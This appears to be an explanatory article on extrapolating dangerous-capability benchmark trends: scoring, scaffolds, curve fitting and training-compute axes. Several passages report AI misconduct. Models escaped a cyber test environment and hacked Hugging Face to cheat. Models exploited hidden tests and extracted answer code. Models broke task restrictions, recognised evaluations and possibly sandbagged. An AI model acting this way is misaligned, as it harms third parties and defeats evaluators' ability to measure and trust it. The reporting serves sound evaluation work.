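# Extrapolating Dangerous Capability Benchmark Trends Across Model Generations

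## What the scores measure and why people project them forward

Extrapolating dangerous capability benchmarks means fitting a curve to the test scores of successive AI models and extending it to estimate when a later model will reach a given level of some hazardous skill. The tests cover biology and chemistry, attacks on computer systems, and long tasks done without human help. Evaluators have collected several years of scores, enough for analysts to draw trend lines. How far anyone can trust those lines depends first on what the scores measure.

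A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and, with suitable software, operate a computer. Evaluators collect their tasks into a fixed set called a task suite. A benchmark is a suite given to many models so that people can compare the results.

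### What the tasks look like

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has examples of each kind. It includes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Other questions cover laboratory troubleshooting. For instance, evaluators may show the model a photograph of a petri dish and ask what a novice might ask, such as which spots are the colonies or what to do about contamination. Other language models grade many of the answers, and the institute says it has not finished checking those graders.

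Hacking challenges are easier to grade. In a "capture the flag" exercise, evaluators hide a short piece of text called a flag in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model passes if it breaks in and reads the flag. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded beginner to an apprentice with one to three years in the field to an expert with ten or more. In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and two years later they solved half.

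In autonomy tasks, a model may have to buy computing time from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that a financial service requires. Both tasks are from RepliBench, the institute's suite of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. On 11 RepliBench tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025.

### From attempts to a pass rate

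A language model can respond differently each time it tries a task, so evaluators give it more than one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute normally allows ten. A model that succeeds in three of the ten has a success rate of 0.3 on that task. Averaging these rates over all the tasks in a suite gives the model's pass rate, the share of attempts or tasks it completes.

Suppose a suite has five tasks, on which a model's success rates are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0. The pass rate is 2.2 ÷ 5, or 44%. The institute reports a standard error to show how uncertain such a score is. This is the standard deviation of the task rates (a measure of their spread) divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The standard deviation is 0.48 and the standard error is 0.48 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.22, so the score is 44% give or take 22 points. A hundred tasks with the same spread would reduce the error to about 5 points.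 Extra attempts at the same five tasks would reduce it very little, because nearly all the spread is between tasks.

A pass rate also depends on how hard the evaluators worked. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and a token budget, which caps how many tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write. Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. After two weeks of concentrated work, the UK AI Security Institute raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Its best scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. The underlying model was the same throughout. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation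 as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

A suite's ceiling is the highest score a model can get on it, which may be below 100% if some tasks are faulty. For example, a suite of 50 tasks, three of them impossible to solve, has a ceiling of 94%. A suite reaches saturation when the best models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The institute's troubleshooting questions may be approaching saturation. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models score almost 90% higher in relative terms, or somewhat over 80%.

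Analysts usually project the trend from frontier models only, which here means models that scored higher than every earlier model when they appeared. If four models score 20%, 35%, 30% and 50% in order of release, the third is not a frontier model, and the best score after each release is 20%, 35%, 35% and 50%.

### Who runs the tests, and what a threshold is

Developers test their own models, usually before release. Government institutes and independent evaluators also test them. The UK AI Security Institute has examined more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and it tests both before and after release, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). METR, an independent non-profit, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Outside testers often have less access than the developer. The UK institute, for example, often cannot train a model further on specialised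 data, and it warns that its scores may be too low as a result.

Much of this testing checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous skill at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, "High" for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for abilities that could open new ones. For biology, OpenAI has a tier for models that can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

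That description does not include a test score, so developers have to choose test suites as proxies for the threshold and decide in advance what score will count as a warning. That score may be awkwardly close to the maximum. According to OpenAI, a low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. In doubtful cases, OpenAI has treated the threshold as crossed.

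### Why people ask about the next model

Safeguards take time to build, and testing a finished model leaves little time to build them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that evaluations from the past few days, together with expert assessments, meant the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of its stricter security rules and planned to bring in government agencies and independent organisations as testers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. It said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected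 systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The classification came 25 days after the public warning, so anyone who wants months of notice has to estimate from earlier models.

Developers who sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

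Evaluators are more cautious about projecting scores forward. The UK AI Security Institute asks people not to read its trends as a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that estimates of how capabilities will evolve be treated as "indicative only". The thresholds may also change. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the document that defines its thresholds, as its models approached or crossed them, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

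### The curves in small numbers

Some measures of ability have no upper limit, and for these analysts often assume exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time, T, is the time in which it doubles:

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here y₀ is the starting value and t is the time elapsed. If models can handle 10-minute tasks today and the doubling time is eight months, later models will handle 20-minute tasks in eight months and 80-minute tasks in two years. If the doubling time is four months, they will handle 80-minute tasks in one year.

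Dividing the months between two measurements by the number of doublings, log₂(y₂/y₁), gives a rough doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. Going from ten to sixty minutes takes 2.6 doublings, which over 30 months gives a doubling time of 11.6 months. Because the start was below ten minutes and the end above sixty, the true figure must be shorter, and the institute's own fit put it at roughly eight months at most. In a May 2026 post, the institute described a doubling every few months and said the pace had increased.

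A pass rate cannot keep doubling, because it has a ceiling. The usual model for it is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor to a ceiling and is steepest at its midpoint:

p(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the midpoint, k the steepness, and e the constant 2.718. This table uses a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 0.25 per month.

| Months from midpoint | Pass rate | Gain over previous four months (points) | Logit | Exponential with the same early growth |
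|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 1.8% | | −4 | 1.8% |
| −12 | 4.7% | 2.9 | −3 | 5.0% |
| −8 | 11.9% | 7.2 | −2 | 13.5% |
| −4 | 26.9% | 15.0 | −1 | 36.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1 | over 100% |
| 8 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 2 | over 100% |
| 12 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 3 | over 100% |
| 16 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 4 | over 100% |

The inflection point is where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. On a logistic curve it falls at half the ceiling, which is 50% here and would be 47% for a suite whose ceiling is 94%. Well before that point, the logistic and exponential curves are almost identical, so an analyst with only the top three rows could hardly choose between them.

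The logit in the fourth column is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A pass rate of 73.1% means odds of 0.731 to 0.269, or 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the pass rate flattens near 0% and 100%, but the logit changes by equal amounts over equal intervals, so it plots as a straight line. For a lower ceiling L, ln(p/(L−p)) gives the straight line. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit.

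The choice of curve matters even when projecting one model ahead. If two frontier models released four months apart score 50% and 73%, a straight line through the pass rates gives 96% for a model released four months later. An exponential gives 107%, which is impossible, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 88%.

### Score, ability and harm

If a trend line for apprentice-level hacking tasks reaches 80% next year, one person may conclude that next year's best model will score 80% on that suite. Another may conclude that the model will be able to do an apprentice attacker's work, and a third that organisations will suffer more break-ins. The trend line is evidence only for the first claim, which is about a score. The second, about ability, needs further evidence, and the third, about harm, needs evidence beyond that.

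A model's real ability can fall short of its score because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that capture-the-flag exercises reflect only limited aspects of real cyber threats, and that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what they intend. It also warns that benchmarks become a less reliable guide to real capability near a threshold, where a small gain in score could be a meaningful step. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models in a mock computer network, the models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but seldom found the other two. Ability can also exceed the score if evaluators did too little to elicit it.

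Whether a model's abilities lead to harm depends on who is using it and what else they have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a gate to represent the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder to represent that actor's skills, money, materials and access. AI may add rungs, but a novice starts much lower than a state laboratory.

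In biology, the evidence that AI helps people is stronger for writing protocols (sets of laboratory instructions) than for carrying them out. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54% in the AI group. CSIS compares this result with a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work itself. Access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole sequence of steps. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and newer models may do better. Even so, the trial does not support projecting written scores forward as a forecast of laboratory success.

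The distance between a tested ability and real harm is shorter for computer attacks, since the whole operation takes place on computers. CSIS recounts how OpenAI models in an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The models caused harm by doing nearly the same thing the evaluation was testing.

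### The choices an analyst makes

Every projection involves six choices, and an analyst normally makes them in this order:

1. **Data.** The analyst decides which models and which scores belong in the series, and whether evaluators elicited them in a comparable way.
2. **Horizontal axis.** Scores can run against release date or against the amount of computation that went into training each model. Only release date gives a calendar answer directly.
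3. **Vertical scale.** Raw pass rates are the simplest option. Logits, other ability scales without an upper limit, and the length of task a model can complete all avoid the squeeze near the ceiling.
4. **Curve.** A straight line, an exponential and a logistic curve can all pass close to the same few points. With a logistic curve, the analyst also has to fix the ceiling or estimate it from the scores.
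5. **Interval.** A single date conveys false precision, so the analyst gives a range with a stated probability, for example an 80% chance that a model will reach the level between March and November 2027. The range should allow for the possibility that the curve is the wrong one as well as for scatter in the scores.
6. **Check.** In a backtest, the analyst fits the method to scores up to some past date, say the end of 2024, and compares its projections with what later models scored.

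## Assembling a series of scores that can be compared

An analyst who wants scores for eight models on one cyber suite usually has to collect them from several reports, which different teams wrote over two or three years. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may implement and score the same benchmark inconsistently. If the later teams used better tools or allowed more attempts, the scores will rise even where the models did not improve. The analyst therefore has to find out how each team produced its scores before plotting them.

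### What to record for each score

| Item | What to write down | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Suite version and task subset | Which release of the suite, and which of its tasks the team ran | Either way; leaving out hard tasks raises it |
| Scaffold | The tools, prompts and software around the model | A better scaffold raises it |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, money, time or steps in each attempt | A larger budget raises it |
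| Attempts | How many tries the model had at each task, and whether one success was enough | Counting any success raises it |
| Scoring rule | Who or what graded the answers, and how the team treated cheating | Either way |
| Checkpoint | Which saved version of the model the team tested | Later versions often score higher |
| Safeguards | Whether the model could refuse dangerous requests | Refusals lower it |

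The date of the report belongs in the record too, because organisations revise old figures, as METR did in March 2026.

The analyst then picks one set-up as the reference, normally the one that most of the models share, and compares the set-up behind every score with it. Scores that match on all seven items go into the fit. A score that differs on one item can still serve as a bound if the direction of the effect is known. For example, a result from a weaker scaffold is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a report leaves an item out, it is safer to treat the score as a mismatch and exclude it from the fit, though it can stay on the chart in another colour.

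The easiest scores to compare come from one team that ran old and new models under the same conditions. Developers sometimes provide such scores in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic toughened its tests for reward hacking (passing a task's checks by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose), and the measured rates rose for every model. In its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company gave new figures for its older models as well and advised readers to compare models within the card instead of relying on the absolute numbers.

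### How far one model's score can move

In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs in open-source Python projects so that the code passes a set of tests. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it with a deliberately simple scaffold that provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The model scored about 33%, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Such scaffolds usually use more computation and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again.

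This gap can move a projected date by years. Pimpale and colleagues fitted one curve to scores from their simple scaffold and another to a pool that also included the best public results. The pooled curve reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, while the simple-scaffold curve reached it in January 2028. On the hacking suite Cybench, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 66% and 55%, probably because people had put much less work into eliciting Cybench scores. An analyst therefore cannot use the scaffold effect measured on one suite to correct scores on another. A uniform scaffold isolates improvement in the models. The best public results are closer to what a determined user could achieve, but they mix progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

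The choice of tasks can make progress look like decline. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, 42 tasks that would each take an engineer more than an hour. Someone who copied that number without the word "hard" would conclude that the newer model was far behind the older one, which scored 62.2%.

Attempts need some arithmetic. Evaluators write pass@1 for the average success rate of single attempts and pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

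pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 and pass@10 scores can't be converted into each other without the success rate on each task, which system cards seldom report. The suite of five tasks from the previous section, with success rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, has a pass@1 of 44%. With ten attempts, the task at 0.3 rises to 0.97 and the task at 0.9 to almost 1, so pass@10 is 59%. A model that succeeds 44% of the time on each of the five tasks also has a pass@1 of 44%, but its pass@10 is 99.7%.

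Scoring rules can open wider gaps still. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it estimates that the model would succeed half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

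| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress, and it comes entirely from the rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains the very wide interval. The 11.3-hour figure belongs in a series because it matches METR's standard treatment of other models. It is best read as a floor, since an attempt in which the model cheated does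 not show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

Prompts may also affect how often a model cheats. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described a scaffold that repeatedly encouraged the model to consider whether it could do more. The scaffold often led recent Claude models to break the restrictions on a programming task, and the grader did not reject the results. Anthropic stopped treating two versions of the task as reliable.

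Human graders cause smaller shifts in scores. Anthropic counts how often a model's answers beat those of experts on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card gave its count as 17. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published three months later, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count as 18. The difference is small, but successive models on this test were also only one question apart.

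A score occasionally falls because models have improved. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a description of a known software flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Evaluators also count inputs that still crash the repaired version, since these point to a different, undescribed flaw. This count fell across generations of Claude models given 30 attempts. Anthropic attributes the fall to newer models being better at finding the described flaw.

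The checkpoint matters because developers keep training a model after evaluators first see it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed the simulated attack "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic itself tests many checkpoints. It found that some checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were stronger in biology and others in cyber or autonomy, so it gave its decision-makers the highest scores that any checkpoint had achieved. That is a sensible precaution, but the maximum over many checkpoints does not belong in a series with the scores of single final models.

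### A fixed budget and its cost

AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours. AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this setup understates what frontier models can do, but scores from early 2025 and 2026 were measured under the same conditions. AISI therefore specifies the token limit and type of task when it reports results. For example, it says that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite.

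The cap also keeps the suite usable, because evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon only if they see where it starts to fail. Without the cap, the latest models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate one. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

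On its two cyber ranges, mock company networks that a model has to attack over many steps, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models, which gain the most from extra tokens. If the cap holds newer models back more than older ones, it flattens the trend as well as lowering the scores. The capped curve is therefore best read as a conservative estimate, in both level and slope, of what a well-funded attacker could do.

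Other evaluators limit money or time. Anthropic held most models in its CyberGym comparison to \$2 per attempt but ran Claude Opus 4.1 without a cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still beat it at reproducing known flaws, so the results reliably show which of the two is better at that task, but not by how much. With other models, the budget can change the size of the measured gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that on two benchmarks of software exploitation, Claude Opus 5 was close to the stronger Claude Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six.

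### How reporting changed on Cybench and a virology test

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic has reported Cybench results in several system cards, but the scores can't be compared directly because the number of challenges and the metric have changed. In May 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 challenges, after leaving out one because of infrastructure and time constraints. This score appears to count challenges solved at least once, not an average over attempts. In September, it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 challenges and reported pass@k for different numbers of attempts, with the model reaching 80% at 30 attempts. In November, it switched to average pass@1 and reported 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

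Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore has two published scores, 60% and over 80%, and the difference is almost entirely due to the number of attempts. An analyst who compared the September figure with the November figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would conclude that Anthropic had made no progress, when the pass@1 score had risen by 22 points.

By 2026 the number of challenges had fallen to 35, again because of infrastructure constraints. *Section 3*, an online digest of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 82% on the earlier 39 challenges, so its score rose seven points without any change to the model. It solved about 32 of the 39 challenges and about 31 of the 35. If the newer subset simply dropped four of the 39, and nothing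 else in the set-up changed, Claude Opus 4.5 had been solving those four only about a fifth of the time. Comparing the old 82% with the new 96% would give a 14-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, twice the seven-point difference on the same 35 challenges.

The record for biology is less complete. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions that combine text with images. Anthropic uses its hardest form, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that the model did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that both had passed the human baseline, but it gave the scores only in a chart. Its warning level was then consistent expert-level performance in every subfield of virology. In the card for Claude Opus 4, the warning level was the experts'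 average score of 22.1%. Anthropic again gave the scores only in a chart, and it now included ten worked examples in each model's prompt.

Anthropic also declared the test saturated in that card, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the experts. Saturation usually means that scores are near the maximum, but a model can beat a 22.1% baseline and still be far from 100%. The test also still separated the models, since Claude Opus 4 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower. It could no longer help rule out danger, but it could have supported a trend line if Anthropic had published the scores. Anthropic withholds some results on biological and other weapons because they are sensitive, so its own staff may be able to build series that outsiders cannot.

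| Suite | Model | Published result | Conditions | Use in a series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% each (22 of 39) | Count of challenges solved | Leave out |
| Cybench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 80% | 37 challenges, pass@30 | Leave out |
| Cybench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 39 challenges, pass@1 | Series A |
| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 39 challenges, pass@1 | Series A |
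| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 35 challenges, pass@1 | Series B |
| Cybench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 35 challenges, pass@1 | Series B |
| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview | 100% each | 35 challenges, pass@1 | Series B, at the ceiling |
| Virology | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chart only | Order only |
| Virology | Claude Opus 4 | Above Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chart only, ten examples | Order only |
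| Virology | Claude Sonnet 4 | Below Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chart only, ten examples | Order only |

Series A has only two points and Series B has four, two of them at the ceiling, so neither is long enough to fit a logistic curve by itself. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both, so an analyst could use it to link them, a technique used to construct ability scales.

### When a score misstates ability

Contamination occurs when test questions or their solutions end up in a model's training data. It raises scores, and it probably raises later ones more, because people publish solutions to old competition problems and developers train newer models on more recent text. This makes the trend too steep. *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one way to check for it. In less than a year, Anthropic's models went from solving under a quarter of the InterCode challenges, which are public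 hacking problems for high-school students, to solving nearly all of them. To check that the gain was real, Anthropic wrote additional challenges that could not have been in the training data. Such a check is most convincing when the private tasks are about as hard as the public ones, because contamination is then unlikely to explain much of the score of a model that does equally well on both.

Refusals lower scores. Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 tasks, fails 12 and refuses the other 8 because they look dangerous. Its published score is 50%, but without refusals it would have scored between 50% and 70%. Developers avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both forms. On one virology task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version for part of Claude Sonnet 4's score because the main model had refused. Helpful-only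 versions do not always score higher, though. On another virology task, the final release versions did better, perhaps because they had more training of other kinds.

Outside evaluators who use the public version of a model are less able to work around refusals, and the problem may get worse. As *Section 3* describes, Anthropic did not block cyber requests to Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to trusted defenders, but it plans to block most high-risk requests in future general releases with strong cyber skills. A series that outsiders built from public versions could then flatten, or even fall, while the underlying ability kept rising, so the analyst should note how many attempts ended in refusal. A statement like the one in the Claude Opus 4.5 card, that Anthropic monitored refusals and saw no loss of performance from them, is enough to rule out refusals as a problem for a score.

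Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment to a substantial degree. A model that does this may deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging, which lowers its score, or use what it has worked out to cheat, which raises it. Evaluators detect both mainly by reading what the model writes as it works. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which not every evaluator gets, and warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating would look like progress in a score series, so it helps to record whether anyone read the transcripts and how much cheating they found.

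### All models or frontier models only

Once the scores are comparable, the analyst still has to decide which models to include. For questions about danger, the frontier is normally the right choice, since the most capable model available determines what an attacker could do. AISI fits its cyber trend to the most capable models at each date. Developers also release smaller, cheaper models that are not meant to advance the frontier. In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as much less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5, and also behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A trend line through all releases would bend downward at that point, even though the best available model had not changed.

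Frontier series have their own weakness in that they favour lucky results. Suppose five models have the same ability and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the five scores will, on average, be about 6 points too high, and because every new record counts as a frontier model, the series will seem to climb. Adding tasks to the suite reduces this effect, as does requiring a new model to beat the old record by more than the measurement error, although this requirement will also miss small real gains.

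The definition of a frontier model must also cover ties. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as frontier if no earlier model scored higher, so they include a model that matches the record. A stricter definition, which requires a model to beat every earlier one, excludes it. The choice matters little until a suite saturates. After that, the looser definition adds a series of points at 100%, which lower the slope of any straight line fitted to the data.

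Data from non-frontier models are still useful for some purposes. Pimpale and colleagues fit the trend over time to frontier models only, but they use every model to estimate how general ability translates into a benchmark score, because that estimate needs many more data points. They assume this relationship is the same for weak and strong models.

Whichever set the analyst chooses, the label should state whose frontier it is. The Cybench scores in the table all come from Anthropic, so they track the best Claude models, which may lag behind another developer's. Because there are so few frontier models, refitting the trend with each one left out in turn is also worthwhile. When AISI did this with its data from before Claude Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

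## Choosing release date or training compute as the horizontal axis

Most analysts plot scores against each model's release date, but some plot them against training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A line fitted to release dates estimates when a model will reach a given score, assuming that whatever drove past progress continues at the same pace. A line fitted to compute estimates how large a training run that score will take. To get a date from it, the analyst also has to forecast when a developer will carry out such a run.

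### What a release date stands for

Pimpale and colleagues use release date because they think it tracks two causes of model improvement, better algorithms and growing compute. Both depend on spending, which pays for larger training runs and for the researchers and experiments that improve the algorithms. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the total increase since OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 10,000 times or more.

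This steady growth explains why a date axis works. If ability rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold, and compute grows fivefold a year, then ability rises by that amount about every 17 months, which is a straight line over time. The steady growth also makes the two axes hard to tell apart. Pimpale and colleagues fitted straight lines to two general measures of ability, once against date and once against the logarithm of compute. Every line had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.91, so a good fit is no reason to prefer either axis.

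### Scaled compute

The compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. This raw count can be misleading because two models with the same compute can differ in quality even if neither uses better algorithms. One reason is that developers often train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient, because a smaller model costs less to run.

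Scaled compute corrects for this. It is the least compute that would have reached the same loss, which is the model's error in predicting text. The analyst first estimates the model's loss with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that remains no matter how large the training run is, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The analyst then looks for the N and D that give the same loss with the smallest value of 6 × N × D.

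For illustration, let A and B equal 1 and both exponents equal ½. A model with N = 1 and D = 16 has a loss 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 above E, and its raw compute is 6 × 1 × 16 = 96. The least compute that reaches the same loss is 6 × 2.56 × 2.56 ≈ 39, at N = D = 2.56. The model's scaled compute is therefore 39, about 41% of its raw compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tests the correction on models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept the training method nearly constant. Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same body of text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. The paper fits a single slope between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. After accounting for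 those starting levels, the slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation with raw compute and 94.9% with scaled compute.

### What a pre-training count leaves out

Scaled compute covers only pre-training. Developers then train the model further, and since late 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as maths problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This further training can improve a model a great deal without changing its scaled compute.

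GPT-5 shows how changes in training methods can distort a compute axis. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later training, and the new methods let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that spent \$200 million on pre-training and \$2 million on later training could have gotten the same results by spending \$20 million on pre-training and \$2 million on later training with the new methods.

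The axis also affects which models count as frontier. On a compute axis, Pimpale and colleagues count a model as frontier if no model with less compute scored higher. GPT-4.5 therefore drops out on any task where GPT-5, which used less compute, beat it, even if GPT-4.5 held the record when it appeared. Comparing two models released close together can also give a badly misleading estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, every year.

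It is also unclear what belongs in the count. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the compute that trained the large one. Counts usually leave out experiments, although researchers use them to find better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses at run time to reason through a task.

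Developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models, which is why Pimpale and colleagues projected software and hacking scores from release dates alone. Outsiders have to estimate the compute. Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5 from the likely number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip.

### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

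Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, relate the two causes with one equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

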